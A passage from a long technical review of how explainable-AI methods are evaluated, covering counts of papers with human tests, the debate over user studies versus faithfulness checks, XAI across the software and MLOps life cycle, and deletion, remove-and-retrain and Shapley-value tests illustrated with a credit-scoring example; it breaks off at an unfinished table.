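The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a professional librarian to search the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers and preprints whose title or abstract contained "XAI", or had a word like "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". A second search kept only the 253 that also had "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people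 scored each of these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human test of the explanations in 128 of the other 237. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

The 0.7% figure treats all 18,001 papers that failed the second search as untested, although nobody on the team read them. Suh and colleagues even write that fewer than eight of every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans have a human test, but they have no data on those papers. The second search also lacks the phrase "user study", the field's usual name for such a test, so it would miss an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 nurses". It would also miss any paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The 0.7% is therefore closer to a lower bound than an estimate.

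Other reviewers have found many human tests in much smaller areas. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) covers 97 papers from five years, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies, some of them from the same paper. These collections may overlap, but the two conference counts cannot because they cover different years. Nauta and colleagues' 22% amounts to about 69 papers and Moshkovitz and colleagues' 11% to about 65, so twelve conferences alone produced more than 128 papers with user studies, even though the counts leave out two years.

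Some of those papers may be missing from the 18,254 as well. Even the first search would miss a paper on "interpretable image recognition" unless it also used a phrase like "explainable AI". The search would also include any paper whose abstract mentions XAI in passing. The 18,254 are therefore a poor proxy for papers that introduce explanation methods.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have human tests. That is correct, but the search would have to be wrong by a factor of about thirty to give a rate like Nauta and colleagues', and the study does not rule that out. Reading 200 of the unread papers at random would do much to settle the question. The sample should contain about 20 papers with human tests if a tenth of the unread papers have them, and none if the search missed nothing.

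A second result from the same study has better support, because the team read the papers concerned. Of the 237 papers whose titles or abstracts used human-testing terms, 109 (46%) had no human test of the explanations, so those terms are not a reliable sign that people tested them. In some of the 109, the researchers argued that their model was explainable by design. In others, they had only trained on data from people or compared their results with human labels. Not all 109 had promised a test, since "human feedback" can simply describe how someone trained a model.

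### Why the counts differ

| Review | Papers counted | Share with a human test | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, 2014–2020 | 22% | 58% quantitative tests; 33% anecdotal evidence only |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers on explainability, mostly 2023–2024 | 11% | 56% claimed faithfulness tests |
| Keane and colleagues | 100 papers introducing a counterfactual method | 25% | 7% compared methods with users |
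| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 cancer-imaging studies, 2017–2024 | 28% mainly experts or users; 20% mixed methods | 48% no validation |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 search results, of which they read 253 | 0.7% | Not counted |

The drop from 22% to 11% may not mean that user studies became less common, because the two reviews covered different venues. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, they found user studies in 19% of papers from CVPR (computer vision) and 20% from ACL (language processing). Nauta and colleagues had included both conferences among the twelve they reviewed. They also counted only papers that introduced a method, while the newer count includes papers that analyse existing methods.

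The papers' topics have also shifted. In the newer count, 19% of papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations. Some of that work is meant for other researchers rather than the people who use a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which neither group covered.

Nauta and colleagues cite an earlier review in which Nunes and Jannach found that 21% of 190 studies had "any form of evaluation" beyond toy examples. This is almost the same as the 22% for user studies, but counting any form of evaluation sets a far lower standard than counting only user studies.

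### Does every method need a user study?

Keane and colleagues call the neglect of users the "original sin" of XAI research. Whether a missing user study is a defect depends on what the researchers say they have achieved.

Suh and colleagues argue that explanations need to be tested with people because an explanation, like a signal, works only when someone receives and understands it. Researchers often assume that an explanation is obviously understandable if it is short or in plain English, yet people often misread short texts in their own language. Even specialists can misjudge their understanding, and Suh and colleagues cite research in which they were far too confident that they understood explanations they had helped to design. The paper also points out that no drug company would sell a medicine based only on simulations and animal trials.

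Computational proxies can rest on wrong assumptions about people. Keane and colleagues describe experiments by Förster and colleagues in which participants rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one, although most designers of counterfactual methods assume that fewer changes make a better explanation. Closeness to the original case is another popular proxy, but a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms and makes no sense as advice. Researchers who improve a method's score on such a proxy without collecting data from people may not be improving anything that matters to users.

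The main argument against relying on human tests is that they can reward the wrong explanation. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that contains the same error can score better in a human test. Herman expects the bias to build up, because journals publish the methods with the best scores and other researchers imitate them. In the credit example, a panel of loan officers would choose explanation A, and a field that relied on such panels would get better at producing explanations like A.

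There are practical objections to user studies besides time and cost. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that they are hard to reproduce because each one has different participants. Lay participants may also lack the necessary knowledge. For example, people who know little about dogs may prefer an explanation of a bullmastiff-recognition model that highlights general dog features over one that highlights what is distinctive about the breed. Nauta and colleagues add that small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far too many to test on people, and that an early user study can lead researchers to abandon a promising idea.

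Suh and colleagues answer the complaint that participants are biased or unrepresentative by pointing out that the same is true of the standard datasets everyone uses to measure accuracy, such as the labelled photographs in ImageNet. This is a fair reply to the practical objections but not to Herman's. People can judge whether a photograph shows a dog, so their mistakes only add noise to the measurement, but they are not in a position to judge what a network computed. A larger and more representative panel would therefore measure plausibility more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly argue that faithfulness tests should use neither human judgements of quality nor human-written reference explanations. Such references describe what the model should have done, which does little to explain why it made a mistake.

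Moshkovitz and colleagues take a middle position. They want more human tests, but ones that measure whether explanations help people do a task better, such as finding a fault in a model, rather than whether people find the explanations plausible or satisfying. To keep costs down, researchers could first show that an automatic metric predicts people's performance on a particular task, then use only the metric for that task. Measuring performance is a better use of participants than asking for their opinions, but it still tests usefulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg showed with their example of random highlighted words that an explanation can be useful without being faithful.

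Herman proposes separating the two jobs. The researcher first produces the most faithful explanation possible in the chosen format and checks its faithfulness by computation, then adapts it to its readers and tests that step with people. For instance, someone might fit a 40-level decision tree to a black-box model, then cut it to 10 levels so that people can read it. The order makes sense, but the cut can remove branches that mattered, so the researcher should measure faithfulness again on the shorter tree, which is the one people will see.

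Herman also considers writing the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method optimizes, by adding the penalty

C × Σ (user's expected output − explanation's output)²

where the sum runs over a set of inputs and C, between 0 and 1, stands for how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. The penalty at least makes the concession to users visible and adjustable. But it also shows what the concession costs. A loan officer who trusted explanation A would expect a high score for the applicant with an unlisted postcode, to whom the model gives 0.3. The larger C is, the more the penalty pulls the explanation towards the officer's mistake.

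Even the strongest advocates of human testing allow exceptions. Suh and colleagues exempt work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, where specialists can check the discovered principle directly, but they think such cases are few. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to help particular users, rather than research into how networks function. They also accept that someone who only wants to know whether to rely on one output may not need a faithful explanation.

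A paper needs a user study if it claims that doctors will understand its heatmaps or make better decisions with them. A paper that claims only that its scores match the model's computations needs a faithfulness test, which a user study cannot replace. A paper that makes both claims needs both tests. None of the reviews reports how many papers have the tests that their own claims require. Suh and colleagues come closest, but they inferred the claims from keywords.

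### What a count of papers leaves out

The count of papers with human tests includes careless experiments as well as careful ones. Among the 128 such papers, Suh and colleagues found 13 that did not give the number of participants and 3 that gave only an approximate number. Some had just two or three experts. Many relied on students, although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security specialists. Many researchers used tests that few explanations would fail, either asking participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, or having them choose between the researchers' own explanation and an obviously bad one with grammatical errors or faulty logic.

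The percentages also do not reflect how the tests turned out, since a paper counts the same whether or not the explanation helped users do better.

Finally, Nauta and colleagues' percentages cover only how researchers evaluated a method when they introduced it, and exclude later studies of existing methods. A method first supported by a few attractive pictures may since have gone through many independent tests, so the percentages don't show what share of the methods in use have been tested. Later tests matter because a few methods are so widely used. In the cancer-imaging review, Grad-CAM and its close relatives account for 73 of the 163 studies with visual explanations, so one good study of Grad-CAM would be relevant to all 73.

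It is uncertain how much a particular hospital could learn from a test of an explanation method on someone else's model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method may be faithful enough for one model or task but not another, or for some inputs but not others. A hospital that uses Grad-CAM on its mammograms would still have to test Grad-CAM on its own model.

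## Where reviews place explanations in the software life cycle

A bank or hospital that has to test explanations on its own model must also decide when to run the tests, who should run them, and what to do if an explanation fails. Some reviewers have therefore sorted the research by stage of software development, from requirements to everyday use. Their results differ, partly because they define the stages differently and do not all cover the same kind of software.

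### Two subjects with one name

"Explainable AI in software development" can mean building software that explains its own outputs, such as a credit system that tells applicants why it refused them. The system's explanations are part of the product and have to suit loan officers, applicants and auditors. The phrase can also mean explaining the AI tools that programmers use, such as a model that marks a line of code as probably faulty. These explanations are for the programmers, and the finished product may contain no AI.

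It is hard to tell from a title which of the two subjects a paper covers. *XAIR* describes itself as aligned to the software development process, but it covers software that explains itself. Arora, Girija and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle*, cover programmers' tools and note that people sometimes confuse the two.

### The credit model in five phases

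*XAIR* searched 227 reviews for advice on each phase of development. The amount of advice varied widely by phase. The largest group of reviews was mainly about designing explanation methods, while only 6% were about requirements and 5% about human-computer interaction. Reports from real projects were rare. *XAIR* therefore offers a collection of advice, but nobody has shown that following it leads to better explanations. The bank from the earlier examples, which scores applicants by 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.6 × postcode, can illustrate what the advice involves.

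In requirement analysis, the bank decides who needs an explanation, what it should explain and what form it should take. *XAIR* suggests describing each group of users by their knowledge of AI and of the subject, their attitude to AI, their responsibilities and their cognitive abilities. A manager may want to know what would have to change for a different result, while an engineer may want to know which features matter most. A refused applicant's question is like the manager's, so the bank would probably need counterfactuals for applicants and attributions for engineers.

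The bank also considers how much is at stake in each decision, how quickly staff must make it, and where they will read the explanation, since a chart that works in an office could distract a driver. A post-hoc method lets the bank keep a black-box model it has already paid for, but if it has not yet trained one, it can consider a readable model instead.

The requirements should also cover what happens when the software cannot explain a decision, and how much uncertainty is tolerable. A program that must always display an explanation will display a bad one when it has no good one. The bank could instead have the program display a message that no reliable explanation is available, and send the application to a second officer. For this, the developers need a way to recognize an unreliable explanation, so they should choose a faithfulness test before an explanation method.

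Design involves choosing an explanation method and designing the screen. *XAIR* recommends first asking whether users need explanations of individual outputs, since written documentation of the data and the model is sometimes enough. If they do, the developers can rule out methods that have the wrong scope, take too long on the available data, or work poorly with features that interact or are correlated. Some methods also have known biases. For example, the importance scores that come with many tree-based models tend to be inflated for features with many possible values. If the bank recorded exact incomes and used such a model, these scores could exaggerate the importance of income relative to a yes-or-no feature like preferred postcode.

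*XAIR* adopts four principles for screen design from a review by Chromik and Butz: combining text with images, letting users ask follow-up questions, offering more than one kind of explanation, and adapting explanations to the user's mental model and situation. Adapting to a mental model, which is a person's own idea of how a system works, is risky if that idea is wrong. Explanation A, which wrongly credits debt, is the easiest to fit to the loan officer's expectations. The bank can safely adapt the wording and level of detail, but the features and their order have to come from the AI model.

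The software can write its sentences from a template or with a neural network. A template, such as "Your score is mainly due to ___", gives the designer complete control, but many applicants will receive identical text and may doubt that anyone considered their case. A neural network can vary the text and suit it to the reader, but it may write something false or offensive. Some researchers combine the two by letting a network write only within a fixed template. If the bank uses a network, it should test both the attributions and the finished sentences for faithfulness, because the network can introduce its own errors.

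In the implementation phase, the bank's programmers can use existing libraries. *XAIR* lists twelve for Python. Ten compute feature importance and six include SHAP, but only three produce counterfactual or similar contrastive explanations. Most of the twelve work with only one of the main frameworks for building models. Only Quantus is devoted to evaluation. Its more than 25 metrics are mainly for image classification, so a bank with tables of applicant data might have had to write some tests itself. The list dates from the end of 2022, and the libraries may have improved since.

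The advice for the evaluation phase is to start with computational metrics, continue with lay people, and finish with experts using the software in its real setting. Each step costs more than the one before, so the cheaper tests should eliminate poor methods early. At the bank, a programmer would first change the postcode and debt and watch the score. Lay participants would then read explanations and predict scores, and finally loan officers would use the system on real applications. The bank can set the standard for this last test during requirement analysis.

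The order is sensible for another reason. Explanation A would fail the programmer's test immediately. Lay participants could expose it only if their test included someone with low debt and an unlisted postcode, and loan officers would probably like it. If the bank skipped the computational step, or used it only to measure length and speed, A could pass the most expensive test.

*XAIR* also distinguishes three things to measure in people. "Goodness" is how an explanation rates on general qualities such as clarity. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the model in their own situation. The third is the accuracy of users' mental models, which researchers can test by asking users to predict when the model will do well or badly. A could score highly on goodness and satisfaction, so the bank would learn most from measuring the accuracy of users' mental models.

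In the deployment phase, the bank would connect the explanation software to its other systems. Explanations would have to appear quickly enough to be useful and must not reveal private data. *XAIR* found very little research on this phase and suggests this is because research projects usually end after evaluation. Much of what it reports about deployment comes from one set of interviews with practitioners.

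### Deciding whether to explain at all

Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022), in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, recommend six core activities.

- Vision definition: the team agrees on the aims of the system and decides whether explanations would add enough value to justify their cost.
- Stakeholder analysis: the team identifies the groups involved and what each needs to understand.
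- Back-end analysis: the team finds out whether the algorithm already exists, whether people can read it, and which kinds of explanation are technically possible.
- Trade-off analysis: the team considers how explanations would affect other qualities of the software.
- Explainability design: designers choose the wording, format and timing of explanations and try them out in prototypes.
- Evaluation: users test the explanations, and the team improves them.

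The first four activities all belong to requirements, so this scheme covers the work before design in much more detail than *XAIR* does. Its clearest addition is the vision step, in which the team can decide against explanations altogether. Its advice on trade-offs adds less, since *XAIR* cites Chazette and colleagues for its own advice on them.

A related review of 229 papers describes effects that a trade-off analysis might cover. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, in *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"*, list nine papers in which explanations harm privacy and five in which they help it. Nine papers mention harm to security, and three mention a benefit. Seven mention higher development costs, and five mention a threat to trade secrets. About 100 papers link explanations to greater trust and 12 to less, though greater trust is a benefit only if the system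 deserves it. These figures count the papers that make each claim and do not measure the size of any effect.

Chazette and colleagues also make more use of mental models. During requirements work, the designers write down an "expert mental model" of how the system works and how people should understand it. In the evaluation, the team compares this model with what users believe and treats differences as signs that the explanations or the system need improvement.

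The comparison is useful only if the designers are right about their model, and with machine learning they may not be. Suppose the bank's designers believe that the model relies on income and debt. Explanation A would bring the officers' beliefs into line with the designers', and the evaluation would count as a success even if the designers were wrong. To prevent this, the designers would have to check the expert mental model against the trained model's behaviour, for example by changing debt and watching the score. The six activities include no such check. Back-end analysis covers which methods are feasible, and the recommended evaluation practices are usability tests, questionnaires, interviews, comparisons of mental models, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. All of these depend on users, so the bank would need to add the computational tests that *XAIR* puts first.

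The evidence for the six activities comes from a rapid literature review and from interviews with 19 professionals at seven companies. The researchers searched only Google Scholar and stopped after 50 papers in a row added nothing new. Of 446 papers selected by title, they kept 79. In the interviews, which lasted about an hour, each participant drew their company's development process and then designed a process for developing a self-driving car that had to provide explanations. Sixteen of the 19 recommended simple prototypes such as paper sketches, 14 recommended interviews during requirements work, and 13 recommended usability tests.

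Chazette and colleagues conclude that the practitioners' recommendations match the literature. However, the interviewers had given participants a list of practices that included those from the literature, which weakens this agreement as evidence. The car discussed in the interviews was also hypothetical, because few teams had experience building explainable systems. The activities seemed feasible to the practitioners, but nobody had yet tried the whole set in a real project.

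All 19 participants recommended working in repeated cycles, so that a team can improve explanations as users respond to them. They all worked that way already, which may have influenced their answers. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a team is unlikely to predict at the start what users will misunderstand. But if user feedback is the only test, each cycle could add to the bias towards persuasive explanations that Herman describes, so every cycle should also include a faithfulness test.

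### Explanations throughout a machine-learning pipeline

Neither scheme covers training data or what happens to a model after release in much detail. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a scoping review from Lund University published in May, covers both. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, is the practice of building, releasing and monitoring machine-learning systems as one continuous process. The Lund reviewers divided this process into data handling, model development and deployment, and sorted 219 papers from 2020 to 2025 by "touchpoint", their word for a specific task in which explanations can help.

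| Phase | Touchpoints | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Missing data, imbalanced data, labelling, dimensionality reduction, clustering, feature engineering, feature selection, privacy, data sharing | A program fills in a missing debt figure and gives its reason. |
| Model development | Model selection, robustness, bias detection | An audit before release shows that scores depend mostly on postcode. |
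| Deployment | Logging, monitoring, data filtering, decision support, audits after release, trust calibration, human correction of the model | A monitoring tool shows which feature is behind a rise in refusals. |

This idea of explanation is broader than the one in *XAIR*. The Lund reviewers included explanations of any of the models in a pipeline, as well as explanations of changes to the data. A paper on why a program sorted customers into certain groups therefore counts, even if it doesn't help explain why a bank refused someone a loan.

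Most of the papers concern deployment, particularly monitoring and decision support, and far fewer concern training or audits before release. The tables in the Lund review list 21 papers for all of model development, fewer than the 25 for clustering alone or the 30 for decision support. This gap could harm applicants, because an audit before release is the bank's best chance to discover the model's reliance on postcode before it affects them.

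The search method may account for some of the imbalance. The reviewers searched Google Scholar separately for each touchpoint and looked at the first ten pages of results. Only three of the 19 touchpoints belong to model development, so that phase was bound to yield fewer papers. But it also averages only seven papers per touchpoint, compared with eleven to twelve for the whole collection, so the number of searches does not explain the whole gap. The reviewers also left out preprints and did not formally assess the quality of the papers. They describe their results as a guide to patterns in the research, not as precise statistics.

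### Two meanings of deployment

*XAIR* reports that researchers have hardly studied deployment, while the Lund review reports more studies of deployment than of any other stage. They can both be right because they define deployment differently. In *XAIR*, it means moving explanation software from the laboratory into a working product, which raises problems of speed, privacy and connection to other systems. The Lund review classifies papers by the task that an explanation supports. It counts monitoring and decision support as deployment because people do them with a finished model, even if the researchers never put their own system into service.

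Suppose a researcher builds a screen that explains credit scores and has ten loan officers test it on old applications. In the Lund scheme, this is a deployment paper about decision support. In *XAIR*, it would belong to evaluation, because the bank has not started using the screen. The many deployment papers in the Lund review are therefore no evidence that many organizations show explanations to their staff or customers.

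*XAIR* covers other reviews from 2018 to 2022, while the Lund reviewers read original studies from as late as 2025. Some of the difference could therefore reflect newer work, or practical studies that earlier reviewers missed.

### From monitoring back to retraining

Explanations from one phase could be useful in another. If a monitoring tool shows that a model has started to rely on a faulty data field, engineers could repair the field and retrain the model. The Lund reviewers looked for such links and classified them as explicit, implied or absent. Most papers deal with a single phase. Researchers who connect phases usually describe how early choices, such as which features to keep, affect later ones. Links from monitoring back to the data or to retraining are rare. Researchers often suggest that an explanation could prompt retraining, but seldom specify what change should trigger it or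 who should respond.

There are a few exceptions. Tomar and colleagues, for instance, built a forecasting system that uses heatmaps to choose among several models as new data arrive. Koebler and colleagues attribute changes in a model's performance to particular features, so engineers can fix a specific problem instead of retraining by default.

The Lund review suggests several reasons for the gap. Specialists in data, machine learning and operations publish separately. There is no standard format for passing explanations from one tool to the next. Academia rewards new methods more than work that connects existing ones, and the benefits of long-term oversight are hard to measure.

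A feedback loop can show a sharp fall in a feature's importance even when the model has not changed. Such a fall therefore does not always signal the need for a fix or a new model, although the Lund reviewers suggest reading it that way. Suppose half of the applicants scored by the credit formula have a preferred postcode. Measured from the average applicant, as in the earlier SHAP example, postcode adds 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3 to the score of someone who has one. If the proportion rises to nine in ten and the bank updates the average, postcode adds only 0.06, which is four-fifths less under the same formula.

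The fall correctly indicates that the applicants have changed, but the decision to retrain the model depends on whether income and postcode still predict repayment as well as before. The bank can find that out only by looking at repayments. Automatically retraining the model whenever an attribution changes could replace a good model for no reason, so the change is better used as a prompt for an engineer to investigate.

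### Comprehensible but unchecked

The Lund reviewers also recorded how researchers had evaluated their explanations. Among technical qualities, researchers most often tested robustness and efficiency. They tested faithfulness, which the review calls fidelity, much less often, and many assumed that their explanations were correct. Evaluation centred on people was more common than technical evaluation, especially in the deployment phase, and researchers assessed comprehensibility most often. Explanation A would pass an evaluation limited to comprehensibility. Researchers seldom tested whether users could act on an explanation or correct it.

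The result appears to conflict with that of Moshkovitz and colleagues, who found claims of faithfulness testing in 56% of papers from three machine-learning conferences. The difference may come from the kinds of papers studied. Researchers who propose a new explanation method at such a conference have to show that it works. Many of the Lund papers instead apply an existing method, such as SHAP, to a practical problem. Their authors may have assumed that the method's inventors had already tested it, but a test result for one model may not hold for another.

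Some papers in the Lund review include checks that are only indirectly relevant. Several research teams compared the rankings from two explanation methods, or from the same method on different models. Agreement between two methods is reassuring, but both can make the same mistake. For example, two methods that are true to the data can both wrongly credit debt. The Lund review also found more direct tests, which change the input and record the model's response.

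The review also compares this research with the EU's AI Act and finds that few researchers store explanations in a form that an auditor could check later.

### Reviews of programmers' tools

Reviews of explanations for programmers' tools also use life-cycle phases, but the phases mean something different. In the Lund review, monitoring means watching a machine-learning model for problems. In the survey by Arora and colleagues, it means using AI to watch any kind of software, for example to predict a server failure, and then explaining the prediction.

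Arora and colleagues divide the software life cycle into requirements, design, development, testing, deployment with monitoring, and maintenance. For each phase they describe uses of AI, difficulties in understanding it, and suitable explanation methods. They recommend similar methods across phases, with counterfactuals in all six and LIME or SHAP in every phase except design. Most of their examples are hypothetical, such as a program that would have recommended a different software architecture if speed had been the priority. The survey is therefore more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of which methods work best in each phase.

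One of the suggestions also confuses the reasons for a model's prediction with the cause of a test failure. For testing, the survey proposes using LIME or SHAP on a model that predicts whether a test will pass, to find out why a test failed. A faithful attribution would show which lines of code led the model to predict failure. Those lines might not contain the fault, because the model may have learned that long files or certain programmers' files fail more often, so a programmer would still have to find the cause in the code.

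In *From Black-Box to Glass-Box*, Le and Le counted studies rather than recommending methods. They searched three databases in January 2026, found 126 records and kept 59 studies, which they sorted into four groups of life-cycle phases. Their results look very different from those of Mohammadkhani and colleagues' earlier review (2023), whose figures Arora and colleagues quote.

| Mohammadkhani and colleagues | Share | Le and Le | Share |
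|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 8% | Requirements and design | 14% |
| Management | 8% | No separate group | – |
| Development | 16% | Implementation and security | 39% |
| Testing | None | Testing and debugging | 25% |
| Maintenance | 68% | Maintenance and operations | 22% |

The same task can belong to several phases, so we can't conclude that researchers abandoned maintenance for programming within three years. Arora and colleagues mention finding bugs under both development and maintenance. Le and Le's implementation category includes tools that detect security flaws and a system, tried out at Nokia, that predicts test failures. They also discuss that system under maintenance, and another reviewer could reasonably put it under testing.

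Le and Le's search terms also favour studies of programming, because every result from one database had to mention code generation, language models or something similar. The rise of language models has probably changed the research too, since 37 of the 59 studies involve them, but the size of that change cannot be measured from the two sets of percentages.

Le and Le also mix studies of tools for writing software with studies of products that give explanations to customers or operators, which this comparison needs to keep apart. The products in their 59 studies include an automated financial adviser, a health monitor for babies and a system that watches the condition of wells. The collection also includes the survey by Arora and colleagues, which Le and Le assign to maintenance and operations although the survey covers all six of its phases. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to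 either subject.

Their findings on evaluation depend less on how they defined the phases. Le and Le judged that none of the 59 studies had fully validated the faithfulness of its explanations; 16 had partly validated it and 43 had not validated it at all. Partial validation was much rarer for language models (4 of 37 studies) than for other kinds of model (12 of 22). Many of the language-model tools give their explanations in prose, the type for which Dembinsky and colleagues found the fewest metrics.

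## Tests of faithfulness by mathematics and computation

Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful without asking anyone's opinion, by changing the input or the model and recording what happens. These tests can expose some bad explanations, but a different choice about, for example, what it means to remove a feature can reverse the result.

### Deleting features

In a deletion test, a program removes features from most to least important, as ranked by the explanation, and records the model's score after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

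The applicant scored 0.9 under the credit formula, 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.6 × postcode. Explanation A attributes the score first to income and then to low debt, while explanation B attributes it first to postcode and then to income. Deleting a feature here means setting it to 0.

| | Following A | Following B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First feature deleted | 0.7 (income) | 0.3 (postcode) |
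| Second feature deleted | 0.7 (debt) | 0.1 (income) |

B ranks as more faithful, regardless of A's appeal to loan officers. Researchers often summarize the results as the average fall over all the steps, including the zero at the start. This average is 0.13 for A and 0.47 for B.

Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published criteria that work by changing the input. Three of them are easy to try on the credit model.

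- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when all the credited features are deleted at once. It is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall when only the credited features remain. It is 0.6 for A and 0 for B, and lower is better.
- Infidelity applies to attributions with numbers. It is the average squared difference between the change in score that the numbers predict and the change that occurs. The SHAP values of 0.2 for income, 0.6 for postcode and 0 for debt have an infidelity of zero.

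The criteria agree here because the credit model adds up its features. They conflict in a model that Shanklin and colleagues constructed, in which features interact. It has four yes-or-no features and gives one input a score of 20. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three possible attributions, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness calculated from each attribution's two highest-ranked features.

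| Attribution to features 1–4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores better on one criterion. The one in the top row exactly predicts the effect of deleting each feature on its own, but its two top-ranked features alone keep only 1 of the 20 points. This difference is not due to measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each criterion tests a different claim about the model, and that a list of features or numbers does not show which claim is intended. A developer therefore has to decide what the explanation is meant to claim before choosing a test.

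### Inputs the model has never seen

Suppose that, in the bank's records, everyone with a preferred postcode has a high income and nobody else does. Deleting postcode then creates a kind of applicant that the model never met in training. The credit formula gives this applicant 0.3, but a second formula fits the same records equally well:

score = 0.1 + 0.8 × income × postcode

Both formulas give 0.9 to applicants with both features and 0.1 to applicants with neither. But for an applicant with a high income and an unlisted postcode, the second gives 0.1. A model trained on the records could learn either formula, so the result of the deletion test depends partly on how the model treats applicants who don't exist.

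With images, the problem is almost unavoidable, because ordinary photographs do not have grey patches in place of their most important pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of an image-recognition network fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached about 64%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on such pictures.

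Their remedy is called remove and retrain, or ROAR. For each explanation method, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch, and measured how much accuracy fell. They compared the methods with a random ranking and with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using the model. Three well-known methods did no better than the random ranking, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat the random ranking.

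Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods, which required 540 altered datasets, and trained five networks for each setting because results vary between runs. Retraining also changes what the test measures, since the new network is not the one that the method explained.

This matters most when features duplicate each other, which is also what makes simple deletion unreliable. If postcode and income always occur together, a model retrained without postcode can use income instead and lose no accuracy. Postcode then looks unimportant, although the original model relied on it heavily. Hooker and colleagues recognize this limitation and recommend deleting features in several stages. In the credit example, the second stage would help because deleting postcode and income removes both copies of the information, whereas deleting income and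 debt leaves the copy in postcode.

### Repairs to the retraining test

Later researchers found that ROAR can also underrate good explanations, which *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes to features with negative scores. For example, fur may be some evidence that a picture shows a cat but stronger evidence that it shows a dog, so a faithful method could give it a negative score for "cat". ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, so the fur remains and a retrained network can use it to recognize cats. Cai and colleagues instead deleted the features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. In one example, after they removed 90% of the features this way using Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 6% lower than after random deletion. The poor result that Hooker and colleagues reported for Integrated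 Gradients may therefore be partly due to the test.

Cai and colleagues also propose keeping the top-ranked features and adjusting only the final layer of the existing network. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes makes this 100 times faster than full retraining. The result also stays closer to the model being explained, because the other layers do not change.

The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer. If a method cuts a bird-shaped hole out of every picture of a bird, a retrained network can learn to recognize the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called ROAD, which disguises the shape of the holes by filling them with noisy estimates of the missing pixels.

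In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that they could often improve a method's ROAR score by processing its heatmaps without using the model or the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, so a better score does not prove that a heatmap is more faithful. They attribute the problem to ROAR's bias towards blurry heatmaps, which also appeared in ROAD.

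*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead trains a network to handle missing patches. The patches are chosen independently of the explanation method and the image content, so their shape carries no information, and the same network can be used to compare many methods. A bank could similarly blank random fields in its training records, but the results would apply to the model trained that way, not to one already in use.

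### Dividing a joint effect

Deletion measures what the model loses without a feature. The Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, instead divides the whole difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score among the features. Let v(S) be the score when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have their baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

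Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding feature i to that set. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The second credit formula, 0.1 + 0.8 × income × postcode, has two features, so there are two orders. If income comes first, it adds nothing because postcode is still 0, and postcode then adds 0.8. If postcode comes first, income adds 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.4. These values add up to 0.8, the difference between the applicant's 0.9 and the baseline's 0.1.

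But deleting either feature lowers the score by the whole 0.8. Someone who read 0.4 as the drop in score from losing a preferred postcode would expect a score of 0.5, but the model would give 0.1. Other models with the same Shapley values behave differently.

| Model | Score with both features | Shapley values | Loss without postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
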